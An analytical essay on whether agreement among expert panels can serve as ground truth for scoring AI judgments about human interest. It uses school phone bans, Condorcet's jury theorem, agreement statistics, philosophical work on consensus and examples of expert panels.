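# Can Expert Consensus Serve as Ground Truth for Evaluating AI Judgments of Human Interest?

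## Human interest, expert consensus and ground truth

AI systems now advise people on health, money, relationships and public policy. Much of this advice rests on a judgment about human interest, meaning what makes a person's or a population's life go better, according to some account of what a better life is. To evaluate these judgments, developers need something to compare them with. Many use expert consensus, which is a high level of agreement, measured by a stated procedure, among people selected as experts. The agreed answers then serve as ground truth, meaning that developers treat them as correct when scoring an AI system.

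Suppose a school board asks an AI system whether banning phones for the whole school day is in pupils' interest. The system says yes and gives reasons. An evaluator marks it correct because most of a panel of researchers on adolescence also said yes. This agreement shows good judgment about pupils' interest only if the panel was in a position to know the answer. The board's question has a factual part, which is what will happen to pupils under a ban. It also involves a trade-off, which is how to weigh the gains against the losses when they may fall on different pupils or in different years. Finally, it involves a value judgment about what it is for a pupil's life to go well.

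### Fact, trade-off and value

Researchers can check the factual part, though slowly. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared American schools that began locking pupils' phones in pouches for the whole school day with similar schools that did not. Suspensions rose by roughly 16 percent in the year of adoption, and the effect then faded. Pupils' reports of their own well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) in that first year, but by the second year after adoption the effect had turned positive, at about 0.16. Average test scores hardly moved, and the team could rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations.

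That was in May 2026. In November, Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) reported in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* that strict bans with pouches add about 0.01 standard deviations a year in both mathematics and reading, which they equate with one to two weeks of extra teaching. They followed 3.3 million individual pupils on one common test and had an extra year of results, whereas the earlier team had school averages from a variety of state tests. The two estimates are very close, but an evaluator writing the item "Do phone bans raise test scores?" would have had reason to enter "no" in the answer key in June and "yes, slightly" by December. The gain also seems to continue beyond the first year, so a difference that looks trivial now could grow.

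Even if the facts were settled, somebody would still have to decide whether better later years justify a bad first one. In Allcott and colleagues' data, high schools gained a little on test scores while middle schools lost about half as much, so a single policy for a whole district helps some pupils and slightly harms others. Averages can also hide losses to particular pupils. Amie Randhawa, lead researcher of the study behind University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not, digital lives of students affect the school*, heard from some pupils and teachers that strict policies encouraged face-to-face contact, while staff at permissive schools told her team that pupils without friends at school might benefit from a wider network online. No dataset can determine how to weigh a lonely pupil's messages against a classmate's better lunch hour.

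People's predictions about a policy's effects can differ sharply from their verdict on the policy itself. In February 2026 Allcott and colleagues, working with the polling firm Gallup, asked 1,801 pairs of parents and children to imagine a pouch policy and rate it on a scale from −1 to 1. Both parents (0.597) and children (0.223) expected it to improve mental health, and both groups also expected better test scores and better relationships among pupils. On the policy itself, parents averaged 0.369 in favour and children 0.353 against. The children's smaller expected benefits explain some of the gap, but on average they expected all three benefits and still opposed the policy, so they must have been weighing something else. The survey does not establish what that was, though young people interviewed for the Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026) raised contact with family in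 an emergency and a loss of trust between pupils and staff.

### Accounts of well-being

*A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Besser's review of Anna Alexandrova's 2017 book of the same name, lists philosophers' three main kinds of theory about what makes a life go well: hedonism, desire-based theories and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want; a closely related view is based instead on life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them or want them.

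Under each theory, the school board would need different evidence. A hedonist would look at Allcott and colleagues' well-being index, which combines pupils' reports of feelings such as happiness, worry and sadness, and would find against the ban in its first year and for it later. A desire theorist would start from the pupils' opposition, but that depends heavily on the type of ban. The Center for Digital Thriving cites surveys in which 64 percent of American high school students support a ban during class, while the vast majority of teenagers oppose one for the full day. The desire theorist would also have to decide whether to count what pupils want now or what they would want on reflection. Someone who cares about life satisfaction would need to ask pupils how their lives are going overall, which an index of feelings does not measure. An objective list theorist could favour the ban for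 the sake of learning and friendship even if pupils disliked it, unless the list also includes autonomy, which would count against the ban.

Alexandrova argues that only a modified objective list theory suits the scientific study of child well-being. She sets hedonism and desire theories aside for that purpose without rejecting them for adults. Besser doubts that this position is stable, because if hedonism fails for children, that looks like a problem for hedonism. If Alexandrova is right, a fourteen-year-old's opposition to the ban has less bearing on that pupil's interest than an adult's opposition would have on the adult's own interest. A panel that answers yes to the board's question may have taken her side without discussing it. Even the claim that bans raise well-being is what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical claim with a value judgment inside one of its variables.

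An answer key can therefore be sound for one part of the question and not for another. Researchers have read studies that the school board has not, and later data can show that they got the facts wrong, so the factual part of the key can be tested. They can also list the losses in the trade-off and estimate their size, but their training doesn't make them better qualified than others to say how much a suspension counts against a calmer classroom. An evaluator can still record a majority answer on questions of value, but an AI system then gets credit for sharing the panel's view of a good life. A system that correctly forecast every effect of the ban but gave pupils' own wishes more weight than the panel did could score zero on the item.

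### How a consensus benchmark is built

A consensus benchmark is a test whose answer key or grading rubric comes from agreement among experts. Its builder picks the experts, writes the questions, collects the experts' answers, combines them into a key and sets a scoring rule. The AI system then answers the questions, and the builder reports how often its answers match the key. In some versions, the experts write criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself, as doctors did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice.

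For *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, Capraro, Globig and colleagues took a large panel through most of these steps on the subject of phones, before either of the 2026 studies of pouches appeared. They were not testing AI. They recruited researchers by nomination and let the nominators decide what "expert" meant. Some nominators named well-known researchers, and others searched Google Scholar for people who had written relevant papers. The 26 claims came from *The Anxious Generation*, a book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that recommends phone-free schools. Claim 26 was that phone-free schools would benefit the mental health of adolescents overall. This is narrower than the board's question because it leaves out learning, and the word "overall" leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed among pupils.

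Of the 106 experts who gave a view on this claim, 69.8 percent answered "probably true", 8.5 percent "probably false" and 21.7 percent "don't know". A builder who used the most common answer would enter "probably true" in the key. In later rounds run by Capraro and colleagues, the panel rated and criticised a draft summary of the evidence. By the end, 93.6 percent (102 of 109) gave a rating of accurate or somewhat accurate to a statement that the evidence was too limited and inconsistent to draw conclusions about the claim. A builder could equally well use that statement as the key. If an AI system told the school board that a ban would probably help, its answer would match the first key, but a strict marker using the second could fail it for overclaiming.

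The experts' answers are consistent, because people can think a claim is likely and also think that nobody has yet shown it. But the builder still has to choose between the two answer keys, and smaller choices, such as whether to count "don't know" answers, also change the numbers. The figure of 93.6 percent excludes the ten respondents who answered "don't know"; including them lowers it to about 86 percent. Excluding "don't know" answers would raise the share who thought the claim probably true from 69.8 to 89 percent.

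Haidt and his chief researcher, Zach Rausch, helped draft the claims and are parties to the dispute. In After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, they read these results under three standards of proof. They concede that the panel offers little guidance to anyone who wants proof beyond reasonable doubt. They think a legislator who asks only which side is more probably right should lean towards acting, and a parent may reasonably act on a mere suspicion of harm. One can accept their point about standards without sharing their conclusion. Which standard fits depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that trade-off can't be settled from the panel's percentages. Haidt and Rausch also called the drawbacks of their proposed reforms minimal, which is harder to maintain for pouches after the first-year results that Allcott and colleagues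 reported.

Other panels vote directly on what to do. In Children and Screens' *Should smartphones be banned from all K-12 schools*, a council of nine researchers and clinicians voted 7–2 for a ban through the whole school day. Dimitri Christakis pointed to the quarter of school time that adolescents spend on their phones. Paul Weigle compared phones with cigarettes and alcohol, which adults do not leave children to manage for themselves. Desmond Patton thought the evidence was not yet clear enough for a universal ban and raised the needs of pupils with invisible disabilities. The tally combines a forecast, a view about exceptions and a view about how far a child's own choice counts, so anyone scoring an AI system against it could not tell which of these the system had got wrong.

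Builders accept these difficulties because the alternatives are worse or do not exist. A program can check a mathematical proof, and a forecaster can wait a day to see whether it rained. Neither kind of check works for the school board's question, because effects on adult life take decades to appear, nobody can observe the same pupils both with and without a ban, and the part about values has no outcome to observe. A panel can at least supply an answer for every item before anyone runs the test.

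An answer that experts agree on has not been verified the way a checked proof has. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined nine AI benchmarks that give each item a single correct label, on subjects such as moral permissibility and irony. They gave 30 items from each benchmark to 117 people online, whose answers matched the labels 69.7 percent of the time on average. When the task was to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, the answers matched only 45 percent of the time, and guessing would have produced 50 percent. Ying and colleagues conclude that fixed labels are misguided in areas that lack the kind of standard of correctness that theorem proving has. Their participants were members of the public and they were studying whether AI resembles people, so a mismatch does not prove a label wrong, but it is a reason to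 ask where the label came from.

### Validity, reliability and stability

Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark presented as a test of judgment about pupils' interest has poor validity for that purpose if a high score actually reflects resemblance to child psychiatrists' opinions, however carefully the makers ran the panel. Reliability is consistency, and the kind that matters most here is inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters score the same item, often corrected for chance agreement. Low reliability damages validity because a score that changes with the rater cannot track pupils' interest closely, but high reliability does not guarantee validity, since raters can share a mistake or an unexamined view of what childhood is for.

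An answer key is stable if it stays the same over time and across equally qualified panels, but stability is not always desirable. Two large national studies are now available, so if Capraro and colleagues asked their panel about the evidence again today, a changed answer might be a good thing. Comparing panels also requires care. The Children and Screens vote and Capraro and colleagues' final statement appear to conflict, but the Children and Screens panel was judging what schools should do, while Capraro's panel was judging how much the evidence shows. The two groups also overlap, since Lauren Hale, Marc Potenza and Paul Weigle sat on the Children and Screens council and are among Capraro's co-authors.

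### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two paediatricians each grade 100 AI answers about school phones as acceptable or unacceptable. Each accepts 90, and they agree on 84. Two raters who accepted answers at that rate at random, without reading them, would both accept 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82 answers.

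Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. For the two paediatricians, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had accepted only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Because kappa drops when nearly every answer falls into one category, raters who seldom differ can look careless, so it is best to show readers both kappa and the percentage agreement.

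For scores on a scale, such as marks from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form this is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the things rated:

intraclass correlation = variation between items / (variation between items + variation within items)

Variation here means variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the variance between AI answers is 4, and the variance among different raters' marks for the same answer is 1, the coefficient is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and a mark mostly reflects the answer. If the two variances are swapped, the coefficient falls to 0.2, and a mark mostly reflects who gave it. Allcott and colleagues use the same statistic with schools in place of answers and pupils in place of raters. They assume a value of 0.1 for survey outcomes, which means that a tenth of the variation is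 between schools and the rest is among pupils at the same school.

The coefficient depends on how much the items vary as well as on the raters. Removing the worst AI answers from a benchmark usually lowers the coefficient, even if every rating of the remaining answers stays the same.

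## When agreement among experts is evidence of truth

Kappa and the intraclass correlation measure how consistently experts answer, not whether they answer correctly. The best-known argument that agreement is evidence of truth is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that people judge independently, which members of expert panels seldom do, and philosophers have since looked for an alternative.

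### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so knowing that one voter was right gives no clue about the others. On these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the group grows, if its size is always odd to avoid ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land the right way.

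For an odd number of voters n, the probability is

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three voters is right 64.8 percent of the time, and a majority of 41 is right about 90 percent of the time. On average 24.6 of the 41 are right, and the majority is wrong only when 20 or fewer are right.

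The theorem also implies that when each panelist is wrong more often than right, adding panelists makes the majority less accurate. If each of the 41 is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 10 percent of the time, so the school board would do better to ask one panelist at random.

### Shared training and shared error

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes also have common causes, such as shared evidence, methods and concepts. Two researchers on adolescence who have never met may have learned the same statistics and read the same literature review, and if the review is wrong, both are likely to be wrong.

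A standard piece of arithmetic shows how much this costs. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' being right. It is the intraclass correlation again, with questions as the groups and "right or wrong" as the score. Correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from question to question, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel behaves roughly like a smaller panel of independent judges:

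effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 experts and a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 40 / 12.7, or about 3. This number never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.3 here, so another thousand experts would raise it by less than 0.2. Three independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time give a correct majority about 65 percent of the time, whereas a builder might have expected 90 percent from 40 experts. The 65 percent is a rough guide, because the formula matches the spread of the votes but not the exact chance of a correct majority.

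Shared error can also make a high level of agreement misleading. Suppose that on eight questions in ten the published evidence supports the right answer, and each expert has a 70 percent chance of getting it. On the other two the evidence misleads, and the chance is 20 percent. The experts are still right 60 percent of the time on average. A panel of 41 will get nearly all of the eight right and nearly all of the two wrong, for about 80 percent overall, and a panel of 4,000 would do no better. About 70 percent of the panel will agree on the right answer to the sound questions, while about 80 percent will agree on the wrong answer to the misleading ones. If a builder with a large panel kept only the items with at least 75 percent agreement, almost every answer in the key would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and others would give a better result, but the builder can't tell which case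 applies from the percentages of agreement alone.

The two premises of Condorcet's theorem, that experts err independently and that each is more likely right than wrong, are hard to justify together. Experts who share a literature may err independently once that literature is held fixed, but if it is misleading, each is more likely wrong than right. Averaging over good and bad literatures makes each expert more likely right than wrong again, but it also makes their errors correlated. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no notion of probability justifies both premises at once. The encyclopedia entry favours a weaker theorem, in which experts only tend to be competent. Under it, larger panels are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

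### Rival explanations of agreement

Nobody can calculate r from a list of answers without knowing which answers are correct. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller considers outsiders in this position, who cannot check a claim themselves. He argues that they may believe the claim because experts agree on it, provided that shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Someone who finds chewed cheese and a hole in the skirting board reasons the same way in concluding that there is a mouse, because a mouse explains both better than anything else does.

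Three things other than knowledge can explain agreement among experts. One is luck, where the experts are right but could easily have been wrong, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. A panel is right by luck if its answer is true but slightly different wording would have flipped its majority.

Miller calls the second rival epistemic misfortune. Experts agree on a falsehood because of misleading evidence, a shared bias, or different biases that favour the same error. His example is the belief, dominant for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. Several pressures with separate origins favoured this mistake. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure.

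Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, argued that such coincidences are too improbable to matter in a large and varied group. Miller replies that this holds only for unanimity. If each of 100 people is 95 percent likely to hold a view, for whatever reason, all 100 will hold it less than 1 percent of the time, but at least 90 of them will about 99 percent of the time. Benchmark builders rarely require unanimity, so Miller's 99 percent figure is the relevant one for them.

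The remaining rival explanation is that experts endorse a common position because it is useful to have one. In that case, they would have endorsed it whether or not it was true.

### The radiation report of 1956

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (John Beatty, 2006) examines a case of this last kind. In the mid-1950s, when atomic tests were spreading fallout, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a committee of mostly leading geneticists to report on the hereditary effects of radiation. In its 1956 report, the committee recommended that people's reproductive cells receive on average no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of exposure) from man-made sources by age 30. In the summary, the committee conceded that geneticists preferred different ways of describing the harm, and it gave wide ranges for some quantities, but it stressed that all the geneticists reached the same basic conclusions.

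Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* reports that the committee withheld much of what its members disagreed about, including how uncertain the results were and how to calculate them. According to Miller, Beatty found two motives for this. The geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety unless the geneticists presented a united front, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Neither motive bears on whether 10 roentgens was a sensible limit. The limit may have been sensible anyway, but the committee's unity was weaker evidence for it than readers in 1956 had reason to think. The summary included some differences, so a careful reader could easily have taken these for the whole dispute.

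In a passage quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty adds that playing down disagreement may be crucial for experts without a good track record. Few panels on children's welfare have one, because outcomes appear slowly. An answer key copied from a published consensus statement therefore omits whatever its signatories agreed to leave out. Collecting each expert's answer privately before any discussion, and publishing the counts, would remove much of this problem but would not correct shared bias.

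Dellsén thinks that committees that hide their disputes remove a reason to trust them. Experts who agree on a poorly supported claim probably agree too easily, so they would tend to agree on related questions too. If they disagree on those questions, their agreement on this one counts for more. In his Bayesian version, the disagreement raises the probability that the consensus is justified exactly when such disagreement is more likely with a justified consensus than with an unjustified one. Suppose a benchmark builder thinks an agreed answer has a 70 percent chance of being justified, and expects disputes on related items 60 percent of the time if it is and 30 percent if it isn't. Finding disputes raises the 70 percent to about 82. The argument requires the related items to fall within the same field, and other evidence can outweigh it. Still, a builder should worry a little if a panel agrees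 on every item in a benchmark, and deleting the disputed items before publication removes evidence in favour of the rest.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. The conditions are matters of degree, and meeting them makes knowledge likely but not certain.

Social calibration, as he calls it, requires experts to share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, and to mean the same thing by what they agree on. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo apparently did not meet this condition. Delegates standardised their demographic data but left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations, so they could act as if they agreed. An expert survey can have the same problem. If panelists are asked whether phone-free schools benefit adolescents' mental health "overall",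 one may consider the average effect on pupils and another whether most pupils benefit. Before collecting votes, the builder would have to specify the outcome, population and period, and check that panelists interpret the question the same way.

Calibration does not require agreement about everything. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways all use the same mathematics, and Miller holds that their consensus covers only what the interpretations have in common. By the same reasoning, a panel might agree that a phone ban raises an index of pupils' reported feelings but disagree about whether the index measures well-being. Their consensus would then support only the claim about the index.

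Condorcet's theorem shows a drawback of calibration. Experts who share the same standards are more likely to make the same mistakes, which tends to raise r. Miller's other two conditions have to make up for this.

One of Miller's conditions for treating expert agreement as evidence of truth is that varied lines of evidence appear to agree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's credibility, and concluded that experts should reach their views by at least partly independent routes. Miller thinks the evidence matters more than the people. Scientists trust a pattern more when different kinds of microscope reveal it, regardless of who is looking. He asks only that the evidence appear to agree, because respectable methods of weighing evidence can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. But no contrary findings may be ignored or suppressed.

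For an answer key, this means asking each panelist what evidence supports their answer and counting the lines of evidence as well as the votes. If forty panelists all rely on the same two national studies of phone pouches from 2026, their agreement is backed by only two studies. An answer key that lists phone bans as good for pupils' well-being would also have to account for the fall in well-being in the first year.

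Miller's remaining condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of study, all of which turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. The evidence still looks varied, but industry funding now explains the consensus at least as well as knowledge does. Miller therefore also wants the consensus to include people with different interests and backgrounds, in this case publicly funded researchers and non-smokers. He compares diversity to randomisation in a clinical trial, which guards against influences that nobody thought to look for. On school phones, a builder would want researchers with and without ties to technology companies or pouch makers, and some with experience of permissive schools.

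Jacob Stegenga disputes this condition. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to consider more of the evidence, but thinks that rigorous methods of assessment can provide whatever else is needed, and that too much diversity makes interpretation harder to constrain. His case is stronger for questions such as how a ban affects test scores, where the methods leave little room for choice. Panelists have more choice when they must combine suspensions, loneliness and classroom calm into one verdict, and a like-minded panel could settle on one interpretation without noticing that they could have chosen another.

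A consensus that fails the conditions may still be correct, and its members may have excellent reasons for their view. Miller says their agreement then adds no evidence beyond those reasons, and a builder should look at the reasons directly.

### Dissent and deference

Some philosophers distrust consensus even when it looks healthy. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people need dissent to correct their views when they are wrong and to justify them when they are right. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, thought science needs a constant stream of rival theories to advance. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, defends Mill with historical cases in which science progressed without consensus. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* cites some experimental support, from research in which groups with genuine disagreement outperformed groups that had only assigned someone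 to play devil's advocate.

These are mainly arguments about how researchers should conduct an inquiry. An outsider who needs an answer today can accept all of them and still side with the majority. Dissent can also be manufactured, as when companies pay for doubt about findings that threaten them, and Miller would discount dissent that financial interest explains better than evidence does. But Mill's argument is stronger against using consensus as an answer key than against relying on it for an answer, because a key penalises dissent. In 1980, such a key would have marked an AI system wrong for correctly attributing most stomach ulcers to bacteria.

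The main reply to the sceptics is that laypeople have no better guide than expert consensus. Elizabeth Anderson and Harry Collins, whose views Miller summarises, grant that bias and interests affect scientific controversies, but hold that science is still the most reliable way to find the truth. A parent who cannot evaluate a study of 3.3 million pupils will usually do better by accepting what most researchers conclude than by guessing. This is good advice even if the consensus is not highly reliable, as long as it is more reliable than the parent's own judgment.

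Expert consensus has to meet a higher standard to serve as ground truth than to justify deference. Suppose a panel's answer key is correct on 80 percent of yes-or-no items. An AI system that is always right scores 80 percent, while one that reproduces the panel's answers, mistakes included, scores 100. The key can still rank systems correctly if their mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A system that is right 60 percent of the time then scores 56 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 74. So it can be sensible for a parent to defer to the panel even though its key is useless for telling whether an AI system has better judgment than the panel.

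Solomon also doubts the value of organised efforts to reach consensus, based on her study of the conferences that the US National Institutes of Health used to hold. She argues that a consensus statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when the evidence is clear. It helps only in the period between, and the conferences usually fell outside that period. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel answer that such meetings can settle questions at the boundary of science and policy that ordinary research never addresses. The school board's question is one of these, so a panel might well contribute something that the separate studies do not. Its most useful contribution would be an explanation of its reasoning, which is missing from an answer key that contains only "yes".

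### The need for a correct answer

All these results assume that the question has a correct answer. In Condorcet's theorem, p is the probability of choosing that answer. If there is none, a p of 0.6 has no meaning, even though the formula still gives 90 percent. The same goes for r, the correlation between one expert being right and another being right. Miller's argument treats knowledge as at least approximately true, so without a truth the experts have nothing to know. Dellsén limits his argument to questions with a fact of the matter that people could in principle discover, and says it would not cover morality if there are no moral truths.

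The correct answer must also be defined independently of the vote. If a builder defines it as the panel's majority answer, the majority is right by definition, regardless of the panel's size, and its agreement is not evidence of anything else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem can still apply to normative facts, including ones that a society constructs for itself, provided they are in place before the group decides. In politics, it suggests, the trouble is often that the question is ambiguous. Voters choosing a president may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and these questions can have different correct answers. A panel can be right or wrong about whether a full-day phone ban will raise pupils' reported well-being by its second year. Whether the ban is in pupils' interest has a correct answer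 only if somebody first specifies what their interest consists in, or if one account of it is true whatever the panel thinks.

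## How expert panels are chosen and their agreement counted

Once a school board has specified what it means by pupils' interest, its question about phones may have a correct answer. Someone still has to choose the experts, ask them the question and decide how much agreement is enough. Organisers have several standard procedures for this, and the same experts with the same opinions can appear united, divided or undecided depending on which procedure the organisers use.

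### Procedures

In a one-off poll, an organiser sends experts a statement, each expert marks an answer alone, and the organiser publishes the counts. Some organisers keep a standing panel so readers can compare the same people's answers across many questions. Panellists don't confer, so a persuasive colleague can't sway them, but nobody corrects a panellist who has misread the question.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get some of the benefits of discussion without the pressures of a meeting. Panelists fill in a questionnaire separately. A coordinator summarises their answers and reasons without names, and the panelists read the summary and answer again. The process ends when agreement passes a threshold or after a fixed number of rounds. AEI, an American think tank, says Delphi is generally regarded as the gold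 standard for forming expert consensus. However, agreement can rise between rounds simply because dissenters drop out. If 70 of 100 panelists accept a statement and 15 of the 30 dissenters then leave, agreement rises from 70 to 82 percent although nobody has changed their mind.

In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for judging when a medical procedure is appropriate. Typically, nine clinicians read a review of the evidence and then, working alone, rate a long list of specific cases from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the expected benefits greatly outweigh the harms), without considering cost. They then meet, and each gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous distribution of the others'. They discuss the cases and rate them again, but the moderator doesn't press them to agree.

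A procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is 7 or more, inappropriate if it is 3 or less, and uncertain in between. But if the panel disagrees, the case counts as uncertain whatever the median. In the classic rule for nine panelists, disagreement means that at least three rate the case from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The Children and Screens council voted 7–2 for a full-day phone ban. If supporters had rated the ban 7 or higher on this scale and opponents 3 or lower, it would have counted as appropriate. If one supporter had switched sides, it would have counted as uncertain, despite a 6–3 majority in favour. A case that all nine panelists rate 5 is also labelled "uncertain", so anyone building an answer key needs the individual ratings as well as the verdict.

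At the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, the researchers who knew the subject best gave evidence in public but had no vote. Panel members were chosen partly because they were not advocates on the topic, and after hearing the evidence they withdrew to draft a statement.

Howard and Sylvan (2021), in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, object to deliberation of this kind. They cite research in which deliberating groups predicted only about as well as their average member, while the average of separate answers was usually more accurate than most individuals' answers. They also report criticism that the UN's climate panel, which works by deliberation, settles on the least that everyone can accept. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones, which someone in a meeting might point out.

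Researchers can also count the positions taken in published papers instead of asking experts. Nobody can decline to be counted, but authors rarely state what they take for granted. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. About a third took a position on whether people are causing global warming, and the well-known figure of 97 percent agreement refers only to those. Counting papers also gives prolific authors more weight, and it works poorly for a question like the school board's, since few studies of phone bans say whether a school should adopt one.

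### A standing panel of economists

The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets, has polled a panel of prominent American economists since September 2011, and AI researchers have scored models against the panel's answers. In its early years the panel drew equally on seven leading departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the organisers chose members for their expertise in public policy and for geographic and political diversity. Members do not apply, and their colleagues do not elect them.

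Panelists and members of the public can suggest questions for the Chicago panel. The organisers usually send a draft to the panelists, who can point out unclear wording before the vote. Each question is a statement, and panelists can strongly agree, agree, be uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The center publishes each panelist's vote, confidence and comment by name, along with the panel's median vote and median confidence. Readers can therefore hold each economist to an answer, which they can't do with Delphi because it hides who said what to protect dissenters.

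Checking drafts doesn't remove all ambiguity. Many recent statements are about whether a policy will have a "substantial" effect. One asked whether suspending the Jones Act, a law on shipping between American ports, would substantially lower petrol prices. A panelist expected small reductions in Puerto Rico and Hawaii and then wrote, "Is that substantial?" Two economists with identical forecasts could vote differently on it.

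Some statements concern human interest directly. One was that a 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation's budget would have no measurable effect on the typical American's well-being over ten years. The same panelist replied with an estimate of lost income, about $30 per person a year. Another statement was that losses in health and well-being among Americans who could no longer afford insurance would exceed the savings from ending a subsidy. Like the school board's question, it combines a forecast with a trade-off, here between health and public money.

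Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the panel's first 80 questions, which 41 economists had answered by October 2012. They merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and treated "no opinion" as "uncertain". Only 6 percent of answers opposed the prevailing side, and 32 of the 80 questions drew no opposing answers. The Chicago Maroon wrongly reported those 32 as unanimous, since panelists could be uncertain without counting as opponents. When Gordon and Dahl also counted uncertain answers as departures, 30 percent of answers differed from the most common one.

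Gordon and Dahl give the example of a statement that new Federal Reserve policies would raise growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. Of the panel, 41 percent were uncertain, 37 percent disagreed and 17 percent strongly disagreed. Gordon and Dahl initially classed this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. A benchmark builder who merged the two kinds of disagreement would record "disagree" as the correct answer, with 54 percent support. One who kept all the answer options separate would record "uncertain", with 41 percent. An AI system that answered "uncertain" would be wrong under the first answer key and right under the second.

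The panel agreed most on the topics that economists had studied most. Questions with a large academic literature drew about 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers than questions with none, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus. The panel split almost equally between agreeing, disagreeing and being uncertain on whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly raise American exports, a subject with little research behind it at the time. Gordon and Dahl think economists converge as evidence accumulates. That is the natural reading, but economists who rely on the same literature can also pick up the same mistake, and Gordon and Dahl decided for themselves which literatures counted as large.

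### Ideology and the economists' answers

Gordon and Dahl also looked for political camps among the panelists. They chose questions on which they expected views about markets or inequality to matter, labelled one answer to each as the free-market one, and tested whether some panelists kept choosing it while others kept rejecting it. The responses were consistent with all panelists being equally likely to give the free-market answer to a given question (p = 0.70). Searches for clusters of like-minded respondents found a few idiosyncratic individuals but no camps.

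Three sociologists, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), reached a different conclusion from the same panel in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*. They used principal components analysis, which looks for the lines along which people's answers vary most, and found one that ran from support for free markets to support for government intervention. An economist's position on it was related to party ties and department, and economists with similar networks of co-authors tended to be closer together. They did not find two hostile factions either. They argue that a panel can agree on most questions while its dissenters line up along a familiar political axis.

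Both findings can be true, but they have different consequences for an answer key. If dissent is random, replacing half the panel would hardly change the key, but if it follows politics, the result on a close question depends partly on whom the organisers invited. Van Gunten and colleagues add that, short of unanimity, nobody can say how much consensus a single group has in general, because the figure depends on whether the survey asked about controversial subjects. The 6 percent therefore reflects the choice of those 80 questions as much as the views of economists.

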